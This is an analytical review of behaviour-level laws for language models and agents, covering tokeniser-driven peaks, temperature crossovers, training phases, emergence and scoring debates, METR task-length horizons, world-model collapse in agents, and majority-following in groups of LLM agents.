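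### A peak between 2020 and 2021

Arnold and colleagues also tried prompts containing only a number. All the models they tested from Pythia, a family of open models, showed a peak between 2020 and 2021.

The likely cause is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Pythia's tokeniser encodes numbers in a range just below 2021 as one token each and those in a range from 2021 upwards as two. The Llama and Mistral tokenisers split numbers by rules that do not depend on how common each number is, and those models have no peak there.

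A researcher who saw only the peak might have thought that Pythia had learned something about the year 2021, and that could be part of the explanation. Mistral and the base version of Llama 3 have a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024, which Arnold and colleagues suggest may reflect the end of their training data. A model learns little about a year that hardly appears in its training text, and such a year is also less likely to get its own token, so the two explanations tend to predict a peak in the same place. Feeding Pythia the number 2020 as two tokens could separate them. If the tokeniser is responsible, the model's output for 2020 should then look much more like its output for 2021.

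### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens appear in the text. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.55 at T = 2 and 0.69 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.02, the program picks it practically every time.

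Arnold and colleagues gave a Pythia model with 70 million parameters the beginning of a sentence about measuring drapes and varied the temperature. The distance peaked at temperatures near 0.02 and 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the lower peak, sensible between the peaks and random above the upper one.

As a check, they measured an analogue of heat capacity in physics, the rate at which the average energy of a text changes with temperature. They defined a text's energy as the negative logarithm of its probability at T = 1. The rate had extremes close to the same two temperatures.

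Even so, the upper peak is probably not a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Water boils sharply because its molecules affect one another, but Arnold and colleagues found a similar upper transition in a very basic language model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, independently of the others. They suggest calling it a crossover, a gradual change between regimes. The results also depended strongly on the prompt. Many prompts produced a transition around T = 1, a transition at a much lower temperature, or both.

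Another possible sign of a phase transition is the way correlations between words fade with distance. In natural language they fall roughly as a power of the distance, and in physics power laws often appear at critical points, so models might write natural-looking text because they run near a critical temperature. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested the idea on artificial languages whose exact next-token probabilities they could calculate, so that they needed no neural network. A branching tree generates each text, much as a topic divides into subtopics and then words. They measured the information that one token gives about another r places away, which followed

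I(r) ∝ r^(−α)

over the whole range of temperatures they tested. The exponent α rose smoothly with temperature in their main language, and they found no special temperature at which the power law appeared.

The tree structure accounts for the power-law correlations. In a binary tree, doubling the distance between two tokens moves their nearest common ancestor up by about one level, and each extra level weakens the correlation by roughly a constant factor. Correlations that shrink by a constant factor with every doubling of distance follow a power law. Power-law correlations are not enough to show that a trained model has a critical temperature, though Kühn and Rosenow do not rule one out, and they mention other researchers who report signs of one in text from GPT-2 and Pythia.

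### Changes during training

Pythia's makers released copies of the models saved throughout training, so Arnold and colleagues could also use training time as the control parameter. The output changed most at the very beginning of training. With very short prompts, such as "I" or "?", and L = 1, the distance also peaked at around 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 training steps.

However, when the researchers compared the copies on either side of each of these later peaks, they found that the model had gone almost straight back to its earlier behaviour. The peaks came from outlier copies rather than a lasting change. A larger L averages out such outliers, but with L = 6 a peak remained around step 80,000. The weights in one layer changed quickly at about the same time, though the researchers say only that the two may be related.

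### Three predictors of the next word

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for a law that would cover ordinary text throughout training. They collected more than 110,000 words in sentences that did not occur in the models' training data, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each word. They tested 1,418 models, counting the copies saved during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used the transformer, Mamba or RWKV architecture.

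The law has three predictors:

- Word frequency is how common the word is in the training text.
- N-gram probability is how often the word follows the few words before it. For "tea" after "like a cup of", divide the number of times "like a cup of tea" occurs in the training text by the number of times "like a cup of" occurs. This is a 5-gram probability because it involves five words. If the full sequence never occurs, the researchers drop its first word, try again, and multiply the result by 0.4.
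- Similarity to context compares the word's meaning with the average meaning of the words before it. A separate, simpler program represents each word as a list of numbers for this purpose.

They then fitted the equation

log P(word) ≈ c + β₁ log P₁ + β₅ log P₅ + β_s S

where P is the model's probability, P₁ the word's frequency, P₅ its 5-gram probability and S its similarity to the context. The fitted coefficients β show how strongly the model's probabilities vary with each predictor when the others stay fixed. All the variables come from texts and outputs, so this is a behaviour-level law.

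The coefficients change in the same order in every model. First the word-frequency coefficient rises sharply from about zero, and the similarity coefficient rises with it. Then the frequency coefficient falls while the 5-gram coefficient rises. Finally all three level off. When Michaelov and colleagues looked at each n-gram length separately, the model's probabilities matched single-word frequencies best at first, then two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. The timing of these phases varied somewhat between models. But in the models that the researchers trained themselves, the probabilities from any two networks had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even across architectures.

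The consistency suggests that the task of predicting the next word shapes this part of a model's behaviour more than the network's design does. If so, a law can leave out the network and lose little, at least for this kind of behaviour.

### What the 98 per cent covers

The three predictors explain between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when the probabilities depend most on word frequency. The share varies by model and falls sharply later in training, but it stays at or above 50 per cent even in the largest models.

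The decline matters because it means the law works best on models that can do very little. Michaelov and colleagues note that most of the improvement on benchmarks comes after the models have learned 5-grams. The fit drops most for the largest Pythia models, late in training, when they begin to outperform the smaller ones.

Suppose a model is asked how many seats there are in 17 carriages with 23 seats each. The answer, 391, is no more common than many wrong answers, the sentence may never have occurred before, and 391 is hardly closer in meaning to "carriages" than 381 is. The three predictors therefore give 391 and 381 almost the same probability. If the model strongly prefers 391, that preference is part of the variance that the law does not explain.

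The variance a law leaves unexplained can be tiny and still include its errors on every hard problem. If one word in a thousand depends on solving a problem, and the law misses the log-probability of each such word by three standard deviations, those errors add up to 0.9 per cent of the total variance (0.001 × 3²), so the law could explain 99 per cent of the variance and fail on every one of these words.

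The law also contains more information than its three coefficients suggest, because calculating a 5-gram probability requires counts from an enormous body of text. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation requires no such counts. The researchers also observed word frequencies rather than changing them. Training two models on texts that differ only in how often one word appears would better test whether frequency explains the probabilities or is only correlated with them.

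The law still helps predict some mistakes. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that large models continue to favour common sequences, and words related to the context, even where these are wrong. A model asked for an altered version of a famous quotation might therefore slip back into the original.

### A transition that belongs to the probe

The peak at 2021 shows that something outside the network can cause a sharp and repeatable change in a model's output. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a more elaborate case. Programs often feed a model its own output, for example to have it revise an answer. The experiment used an artificial version of this, in which 96 tokens form a ring. In each round, the program visits every position in random order and replaces its token with one drawn from the model's probabilities given the r neighbours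 on each side.

He ran two copies of the ring that differed in one token and gave both the same sequence of random numbers. Wherever the neighbouring tokens were the same in both copies, the copies drew the same new token, so any later difference had to come from the original one. The difference spread at high temperatures, but at low temperatures the ring froze and the difference died out. The change came at a critical temperature between 0.4343 and 0.4391, and its mathematical form matched directed percolation, a well-studied class of transitions in physics.

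For four months, Vera Zúñiga mistook properties of his measurement procedure for properties of language models. He had first tested the procedure on a simple grid system, in which theory predicts cell by cell how a difference spreads, and had found no errors.

At a temperature of 0.02, the newline character filled 81 of the frozen ring's 96 positions. The program nearly always picks the most likely token at temperatures this low. For one Pythia model, repeatedly picking the most likely token led to the newline character from 18 of 24 random starting points. Once newlines surround a position, the most likely token there is another newline.

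Several controls support this explanation. When Vera Zúñiga added a token marking the beginning of a text, without changing the model, the most common token's share of the ring fell by about two thirds. When he showed the model four neighbours on each side instead of two, the collapse that had distinguished Pythia disappeared. He also tried models trained to fill in missing words, the same task they perform in the ring, and they showed no transition even at 0.02. In ordinary generation, where the program never goes back to replace a token, a planted difference persisted in all 32 trials he ran on each of three Pythia models.

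I think "belongs to the probe" is slightly too strong. A version of GPT-2 did not collapse under the same procedure, so the freezing needs both the ring and a model whose most likely tokens lead to newlines. But the transition vanishes when the model has two more words of context on each side, so it is not a general property of that model.

### A test for order parameters

Vera Zúñiga's remedy is to change either the model or the procedure while keeping the other fixed. A quantity that describes the model should stay roughly the same under reasonable changes to the procedure, but change when the model changes in relevant ways.

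He measured how fast the difference between the two rings grew at several stages of training. The growth rate was −0.02 at step 256, 0.07 at step 512 and 0.19 at step 1,000. The ring was the same every time, so the change came from the model. But the growth rate was useless for ranking ten different models, because their order changed from one set of random numbers to the next. The most common token's share of the ring ranked them consistently, even when he varied the temperature and the number of neighbours.

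Researchers can test any proposed order parameter for text in the same way. To check the peak at 42, they could reword the question, swap the order of "True" and "False", or write the numbers as words. If the peak stays at 42 with each change, the tokeniser is an unlikely explanation.

But a quantity can be the same in every model without being an artefact of the measurement. The most interesting feature of the training phases found by Michaelov and colleagues is that they hardly depend on the architecture. The measurement alone does not produce these phases, because the coefficients start near zero in an untrained model. A test for artefacts therefore needs at least one case where the effect should be absent, such as an untrained network or a model that knows only word frequencies.

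### Do abilities appear suddenly?

How a researcher scores answers is also part of the procedure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, scores stay close to chance as models grow, then rise well above it beyond a critical size, which the paper described as a phase transition.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and it scores a point only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, its expected score is p¹⁰.

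| Chance of getting each token right | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Language models can improve steadily as they get larger while their whole-answer scores stay almost flat and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted continuous measures instead, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

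The critique has had practical success. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that continuous measures make results on five well-known benchmarks over 80 per cent predictable from experiments that use 0.01 per cent of the final computing power. It also describes a method that samples answers repeatedly until the model succeeds. A small model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always fail on a single try, but researchers can track its improvement by counting the attempts it needs.

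An all-or-nothing score can still be the right measure. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, and anyone relying on a model for such work needs to know when whole answers become reliable. The jump in the score is real, but it does not show that anything inside the model changed abruptly.

Some jumps in performance between model sizes remain when the measure changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that differed only in their random starting point on addition problems of lengths not seen in training. The models fell into distinct groups of good and bad performers, both when scored by exact matching and when scored by a continuous measure, the largest error on any token of the correct answer. If larger models fall into the good group more often, the average over many training runs can rise smoothly with size while any single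 series of models appears to jump.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models moved back and forth between different ways of generalising during training. These shifts appeared in the probabilities of right and wrong answers as well as in scores, while performance on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation for some sudden rises in performance. As models grow, performance on hard questions first gets worse and then improves, while performance on easy questions improves, dips and then improves steadily. At first the two trends cancel out, so they barely show in the overall score, which climbs once performance on both kinds of question is improving.

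The dispute continued in 2026. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) defends the view that emergence comes from thresholds in the scoring. It proposes scoring the same models with the original measure and a continuous one, using the continuous curve to predict where the original score will jump, and comparing the prediction with the result. A jump in the continuous curve would be evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in errors on single examples and inside networks during single training runs, so the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all.

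Even a genuine jump need not be a phase transition as physicists understand it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out that physical control parameters are usually a single quantity, such as temperature. A larger language model often has more parameters and more training data at once. Physicists also expect a transition to become sharper in a predictable way as the system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the relation, leaving out smaller corrections, as

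A_s(λ) ≈ F((λ − λ_c) s^(1/ν))

where A_s is the performance of a system of size s, λ the control parameter, λ_c its critical value and ν a constant. If this is right, curves for systems of different sizes should fall on top of one another once each has been rescaled.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applied a related test to transformers learning an artificial language. Its theory predicts that the training needed before an ability appears grows with the square root of the number of properties in the language, so four times as many properties should require twice as much training. The experiments checked this by dividing training time by that square root, which should make the jumps in ability line up across languages. Passing this test is much harder than finding one steep curve, because the theory has to predict the position of the jump correctly in several languages at once.

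### Sigmoid laws for abilities

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a proposal from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, treats certain abilities as sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. A standard sigmoid has the form

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(x − τ)))

where y is the performance, x the control parameter, τ the threshold at which performance reaches one half, and γ the sharpness. Performance rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 4.4/γ. If x is the base-10 logarithm of computing power, a γ of 4.4 means that this rise takes ten times as much computing power. With a γ of 44 it takes only about 26 per cent more.

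*Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports that a sigmoid was the better model in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities and predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws. Data complexity accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the sigmoid's threshold, and training dynamics for 76 per cent in its sharpness. After rescaling, a single curve explained 94 per cent of the variance across architectures.

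These results would be impressive if other researchers could repeat them, but the sigmoid's good fit is the least surprising part. Any score that rises steadily from near zero to near 100 per cent is roughly S-shaped, whereas a power law has no ceiling. The ten-token score in the table above would also follow an S-shaped curve if the chance of getting each token right rose smoothly towards one. The proposal links its curve to three different theories, based on mean fields, percolation and random jumps over barriers, so a good fit does not show which is correct.

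The claim about thresholds is more informative. If data complexity determines the threshold, a researcher could measure the complexity of a new task, predict how large a model would need to be, and then test the prediction by training smaller and larger models. The prediction should hold under a continuous score as well as the original one.

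## Can the conduct of trained agents be explained without a world model?

Each action an agent takes changes what it encounters next, so explaining its conduct from outside requires variables that describe its history as well as its present situation. Foraging is a good test case, because an animal or program that responded only to what it could see would lose track of food it had already found.

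### A forager in a large arena

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It eats cows, which appear at fixed points, wander, and become scarce where it has eaten them. Lakes provide unlimited water. There are predators near the food, and they chase the agent when they have a clear view of it. The program generates a new layout for each episode, so the agent cannot learn in training where the cows will be.

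The reward depends on the agent's levels of health, food, drink and energy. At each step, the agent receives 0.5 if all four are above half their maximum, 0.3 if one has dropped below half, and less if more than one has. It receives nothing extra for exploring or going back to a place.

The agent's network is recurrent, which means that it passes a hidden state, here 512 numbers, from each step to the next. This hidden state is its only memory. The training is "model-free", meaning that it adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earn reward, and no component of the agent is designed to predict how the arena will change.

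After three billion training steps, the researchers froze the weights and put the agents in new arenas. The agents first travelled in widening loops around their starting points, much as ants do when somebody has moved their nest. Later they took direct routes back to food patches they had already visited, but kept exploring between visits.

Agents early in training instead stayed near the starting point for long periods, which the researchers call "fishing". At around 20,000 training iterations, they began to travel much further and make tools much more often. This looks like a behavioural phase transition with training time as the control parameter. However, the baseline settings also schedule pruning, which removes most of the network's weights, for step 20,000, so the training schedule may have helped cause the jump.

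### Which patch does the agent go back to?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a regression to find out what makes an agent return to one patch and not another. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the agent chooses a patch and each x is a fact about the agent's history with it. They fitted the equation to 7,978 revisiting decisions by five agents, and dated each decision to 50 steps before the agent ate.

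| Feature of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | 0.53 |
| Error in the agent's position estimate there | 0.09 |
| Encounters with predators there | −0.09 |
| Past eating there | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Past drinking there | 0.01 |

The agents preferred patches where they had seen many cows and patches they had visited recently. Each one-unit increase in the number of cows multiplied the odds of a return by about 1.7 (e^0.53), and each one-unit increase in the time since the last visit multiplied them by about 0.55. The agents also avoided predators and heavily grazed patches, but these effects were much smaller.

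The regression does not include distance, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues list proximity among the things that guide the agents. This is a serious gap because a patch the agent visited recently is usually close by, so the largest coefficient in the table may partly measure distance.

The regression also predicts individual choices poorly. Its reported log-likelihood implies that it gives the agent's choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With nearly 8,000 decisions, an effect can be highly statistically significant and still leave most of the agent's conduct unexplained.

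During training, the network had to output a guess at the agent's position, and one of the regression's variables is the error in that guess. An output counts as behaviour, so the regression is still a behaviour-level explanation, but it would not work unchanged on an agent without this output.

### Where the agent keeps its position

The extra output had its own training objective. If p is the agent's true position relative to its starting point and p̂ is its guess, training also reduced

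L = E[ ‖p̂ − p‖² ]

alongside the main objective of earning reward. The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden state. From the 512 numbers at one moment, a probe could tell better than chance where the agent had been, or would be, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps away in either direction.

The researchers also tested agents that lacked either recurrent memory or the position objective. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in local loops and died much sooner. Agents with memory but no position objective performed worse than the full agents in large arenas, though not in small ones, and their movement patterns looked much the same. The probes did no better than chance on these agents.

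The agents had no explicit world model, in that no component predicted what the arena would do next, but they did have an internal representation of their own position because the researchers had trained them to carry that information. The paper describes planning-like behaviour as emerging purely from the network's dynamics, which is misleading for an ability that had its own training objective.

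The position estimate is a representation in the strict sense only if the agent steers by it. The drop in performance without the extra objective suggests that it does, but removing that objective changes the whole course of training, and the objective might have helped in some other way. A more direct test would alter the hidden state so that the probe reads a position 20 squares too far east. If the agent steers by the estimate, it should then miss its patch by about 20 squares to the west.

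The agents trained without the position objective are more interesting for explaining behaviour without representations, because they moved in much the same way even though a linear probe found no position in them. They may have stored position in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or used less than full coordinates, such as a rough estimate of the direction to the starting point. Their paths do not show which. The failure of the memoryless agents shows that good foraging here depends on information from the past, but not what that information is.

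The probes' success in predicting future positions is weak evidence of planning. An agent close to the northern edge will probably be further south in 100 steps whether or not it has planned anything, so its present position helps to predict its future one. The theorem that general agents contain world models does not settle the question either, because it applies to agents that can achieve many different goals, and these agents had a single reward.

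### Dividing conduct into segments

A regression on separate choices ignores how an agent switches between kinds of activity. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore also sorted the agents' movements into short-range, mid-range and long-range travel, using turning angle and step size over windows of seven steps. Short-range travel was common near food, and mid-range travel often coincided with predators. The agent's food level and the presence of predators were among the best predictors of a switch from one type of travel to another.

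*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) gives a general method for this kind of description, using only a record of situations, actions and rewards. A decision tree divides the situations into regions using simple thresholds, such as "speed below 0.05". The method chooses thresholds so that the agent's actions, later rewards and changes in situation are similar within each region. It then counts how often the agent passes from each region to each of the others.

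The first example is a car on a straight road with a wall at each end. The car's state is its position and speed, and at every step it accelerates slightly to the left or right. Trees that gave equal weight to actions, rewards and changes in position and speed predicted the car's actions almost as well as trees built only for that purpose. They were noticeably worse at predicting future reward than trees built only for reward, because future reward can vary a lot within a region where the car always takes the same action.

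The car's position and speed fully describe its situation. A ForageWorld agent, however, responds to things it saw hundreds of steps ago, so a tree that split only on its present surroundings would group together situations in which the agent acts differently. The researcher would have to add facts about the past, such as the time since the agent last visited each patch, and guess which ones matter.

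In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) look for segments that recur across many recordings, without using rewards, and attribute each action to a segment. In four environments, their explanations were more faithful to the agent than explanations based on whole recordings, and people preferred them. It is useful to know, for example, that an action belongs to a stretch of fleeing, and this becomes an explanation in Woodward's sense when we can also say what would have stopped the agent from fleeing.

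### Success and the length of the task

Task length has attracted the most attention as the governing variable for agents built on language models. It is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple law for METR's data, which came mostly from software and research engineering. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

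P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the law of radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a version of the same paper, offers a rationale: a task may consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. If longer tasks simply have more such steps, and each step is equally risky, success falls exponentially with length.

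The law predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, because setting P(t) to 0.8 gives t = h log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h.

METR has published 50% and 80% time horizons for several models. For Claude Opus 4.5 they are 289 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, whereas a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview they are at least 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at most 0.19, whereas a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours. Both models are therefore less reliable on shorter tasks than they would be if their failure rate were constant.

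These ratios are not two independent measurements compared with each other. METR fits a curve to a model's results on all the tasks and reads both horizons off it. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon on this curve is h × 4^(−1/b), so the ratio of the horizons is just another way of reporting b, which is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and at most 0.84 for Mythos Preview. Could the choice of curve have produced the discrepancy? Probably not. If results followed Ord's law exactly, a curve of METR's form with the same midpoint and the same slope there would give a ratio of 0.37, which is even further from 0.09.

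Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post of February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that replaces the constant rate with

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original law, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task gets longer. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. These values changed little as models improved, and the value for people was lower, at about 0.37.

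| Task length | Success, constant rate | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the ratio of the horizons is 0.15, which is much closer to METR's figures. Hamilton also compared this curve with METR's and found that METR's fitted slightly better. The two curves are similar in the middle but very different at the ends. The task length that a model can complete 99 per cent of the time is twenty times as great on METR's curve as on Hamilton's. Ord notes that the data do not show which is right, so neither curve can yet be relied on to predict the length of task an agent can complete that reliably.

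### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A falling failure rate may mean that an agent gets safer as it works, perhaps because the early steps are riskier, but it can also arise because tasks differ in difficulty. Results that record only a task's length and whether the agent succeeded do not show when a failure happened.

Suppose that every task has a constant failure rate, but half are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's average success rate falls to 80 per cent for tasks of about 40 minutes and to 50 per cent for tasks of about 3 hours, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.22. This happens without any change in the agent while it works, because the hard tasks cause failures even when they are short and the easy ones keep the average up when they are long.

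Spreading the failure rates out smoothly takes this further. If the rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, the average success is exactly

P(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with b equal to 1, and its ratio is 0.25. The ratio falls further if difficulty varies more, or if the agent cannot do a few of the tasks, however short they are. If one task in ten is impossible for the agent and the rest follow Ord's law, the ratio is 0.20.

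Ord's original idea may therefore hold for each kind of task but not for the average. Two experiments could test this. One is to record the point at which each attempt goes wrong. The other is to build long tasks from copies of a single short one, so that length varies while difficulty per minute stays the same. If success then falls exponentially, the variety of METR's tasks explains the departure from the law. Someone with an unusually hard kind of task would then overestimate the agent's chances by using the average curve.

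### When the agent's record of the world goes wrong

Task length does not show what makes a task hard. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) varied two other properties. State size is the number of things the agent must track, such as rooms, containers and objects. State dependency is the number of conditions that must hold before an action is possible. For example, a door might open only if the agent has the key and has thrown a switch.

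The experiments used three purpose-built simulated environments: a puzzle about moving objects, a network of rooms and doors, and a set of software tools that depend on one another's results. A simulator recorded the true state of the world after every action. In the main experiment, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted the puzzle 100 times at each of 16 combinations of state size (5, 10, 20 or 40) and state dependency (1, 2, 4 or 6), with at most 40 steps per attempt.

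At a state size of 5, the agent always succeeded. At 10, its success varied with state dependency, and at 20 and above it always failed. A finer scan at the lowest state dependency placed the boundary between success and failure at a state size of about 14. In the network of rooms, both state size and state dependency affected success, so the boundary ran diagonally across the grid. In the tools environment, the boundary was at lower values.

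Accumulating small errors can make success fall steeply, rather than gradually as Song and Cai argue, because success requires the whole task to go right. Suppose that the agent handles each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time at a state size of 5, 98 per cent at 10 and 85 per cent at 20. Over 40 steps, its chances of making no mistake are 96 per cent, 45 per cent and 0.2 per cent. A moderate decline in accuracy at each step produces a steep drop in success, as it does when a language model has to get every token of an answer right. Song and Cai also chose the puzzle for the main experiment partly because a pilot study had shown a steep drop there. They claim only a transition on a finite grid, and have no scaling law for how it should sharpen.

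The position of the boundary depends on both the model and the surrounding program. It was at 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. The paper concludes that stronger models reach the boundary later, but the smaller GPT-4o mini reached it later than GPT-4o.

The "world model" in the title is a written record of the world. At each step, one call to the language model (the Planner) reads the record and picks an action, then another call (the Updater) revises the record based on what happened. Song and Cai checked the record against the true state. They counted it as failed when its average accuracy over several steps dropped below one half, and compared the timing of that failure with that of the agent's first impossible action.

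Among failed attempts near the boundary that included both a failure of the record and an impossible action, the record failed first in 71 to 78 per cent, depending on the environment and the model. In most of the rest, both happened at the same step, and the impossible action came first in at most 3 per cent. The median lead was two steps. In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5's record was 84 per cent accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 39 per cent accurate when that action occurred.

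This order fits the idea that the agent acts badly because its record is wrong, but does not prove that idea. An agent can also make a foolish move that the rules allow, which the comparison would miss. A better test would be to replace the record with the true state at every step. If the agent then succeeded at a state size of 20, the record was the problem, and if it still failed, the problem was its planning.

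### Which of these findings need representations?

The written record meets even the strict standard for a representation, because it stands for rooms and keys, the Planner uses it for that reason, and it can be false. "The agent tried the door because its record wrongly listed the key" is a good explanation, and it would fail without the word "wrongly". Because anyone can read the record without examining activations, an explanation can cite a representation and still be behaviour-level.

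The boundary itself can be described without referring to internal representations, because state size and state dependency are properties of the task. The law relating success to task length doesn't refer to them either, and would hold equally well for agents that fail for different reasons. The regression on food patches requires the agent's history but doesn't specify how the agent stores it.

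The ForageWorld agent's position estimate is the hard case for explanations without a world model. Calling it an "estimate" is justified if doing so helps predict something that the behavioural variables do not, such as which way the agent will go wrong when someone disturbs its hidden state. Until someone has tested this, we can describe everything the probes found by saying that the hidden state carries information about position.

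### Agreement in groups of agents

The case for explaining agents' behaviour with a few collective variables is stronger when there are many agents, because the details of individuals may average out. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each of N agents one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", so there was no reason to prefer either. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and prompted it to choose which opinion to support.

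Their order parameter is the average opinion

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents holding each opinion. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nearly all the models they tested, the probability that an agent picked the first opinion followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very large β it always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest.

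An agent that follows this rule has an expected opinion of tanh(βm), so the average settles where

m = tanh(βm)

Zero is always a solution. To see whether there are others, start with m at 0.5 and apply the right-hand side again and again, as if all the agents updated at once:

| Rounds | β = 0.8 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
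| 10 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

For β = 0.8, any majority disappears. For any positive m, tanh(0.8m) is less than 0.8m and therefore less than m, so 0 is the only solution. For β = 1.5, there are also solutions at about 0.86 and −0.86, and even a tiny majority grows until 93 per cent of the group agrees. The transition occurs at β = 1 and is second-order, because the size of the majority grows continuously from zero above that point.

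Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Chance fluctuations easily remove the last of them if this number is below about one, which requires

β > ½ ln N

With β at 1.5, the limit is about 20 agents. Larger groups keep a solid majority, but the time they would have to wait for everyone to agree at once grows exponentially with group size.

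In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew while the required value rose, so each of these models had a critical group size where the two met. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they tried. The researchers compare these numbers with the roughly 200 people often given as the limit for informal human groups, but the comparison is loose because people in such groups do more than read a list of opinions.

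### Do the critical group sizes hold up?

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurements with newer models. As the list got longer, β again fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of Llama 3, but not for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model. Itkin concluded that the last three models have no critical group size.

His group sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones, because he asks when β falls below 1, the point at which any majority disappears, rather than when complete agreement becomes impractical. DeepSeek's β stays at about 1.9, so a majority persists in a group of any size. By De Marzo and colleagues' criterion, the same value would allow complete agreement only up to about 45 agents.

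Itkin also added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and β no longer fell with group size. He attributes the original decline to the model misreading long lists. But GPT-4o's answers also showed no decline when he asked it only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had found that models counted about equally well in lists of different lengths. The model can apparently find the majority in a long list when asked for it, but fails to use it when asked to choose an opinion to support. Under either explanation, the critical size depends on how the prompt presents the group, and adding one sentence can eliminate it.

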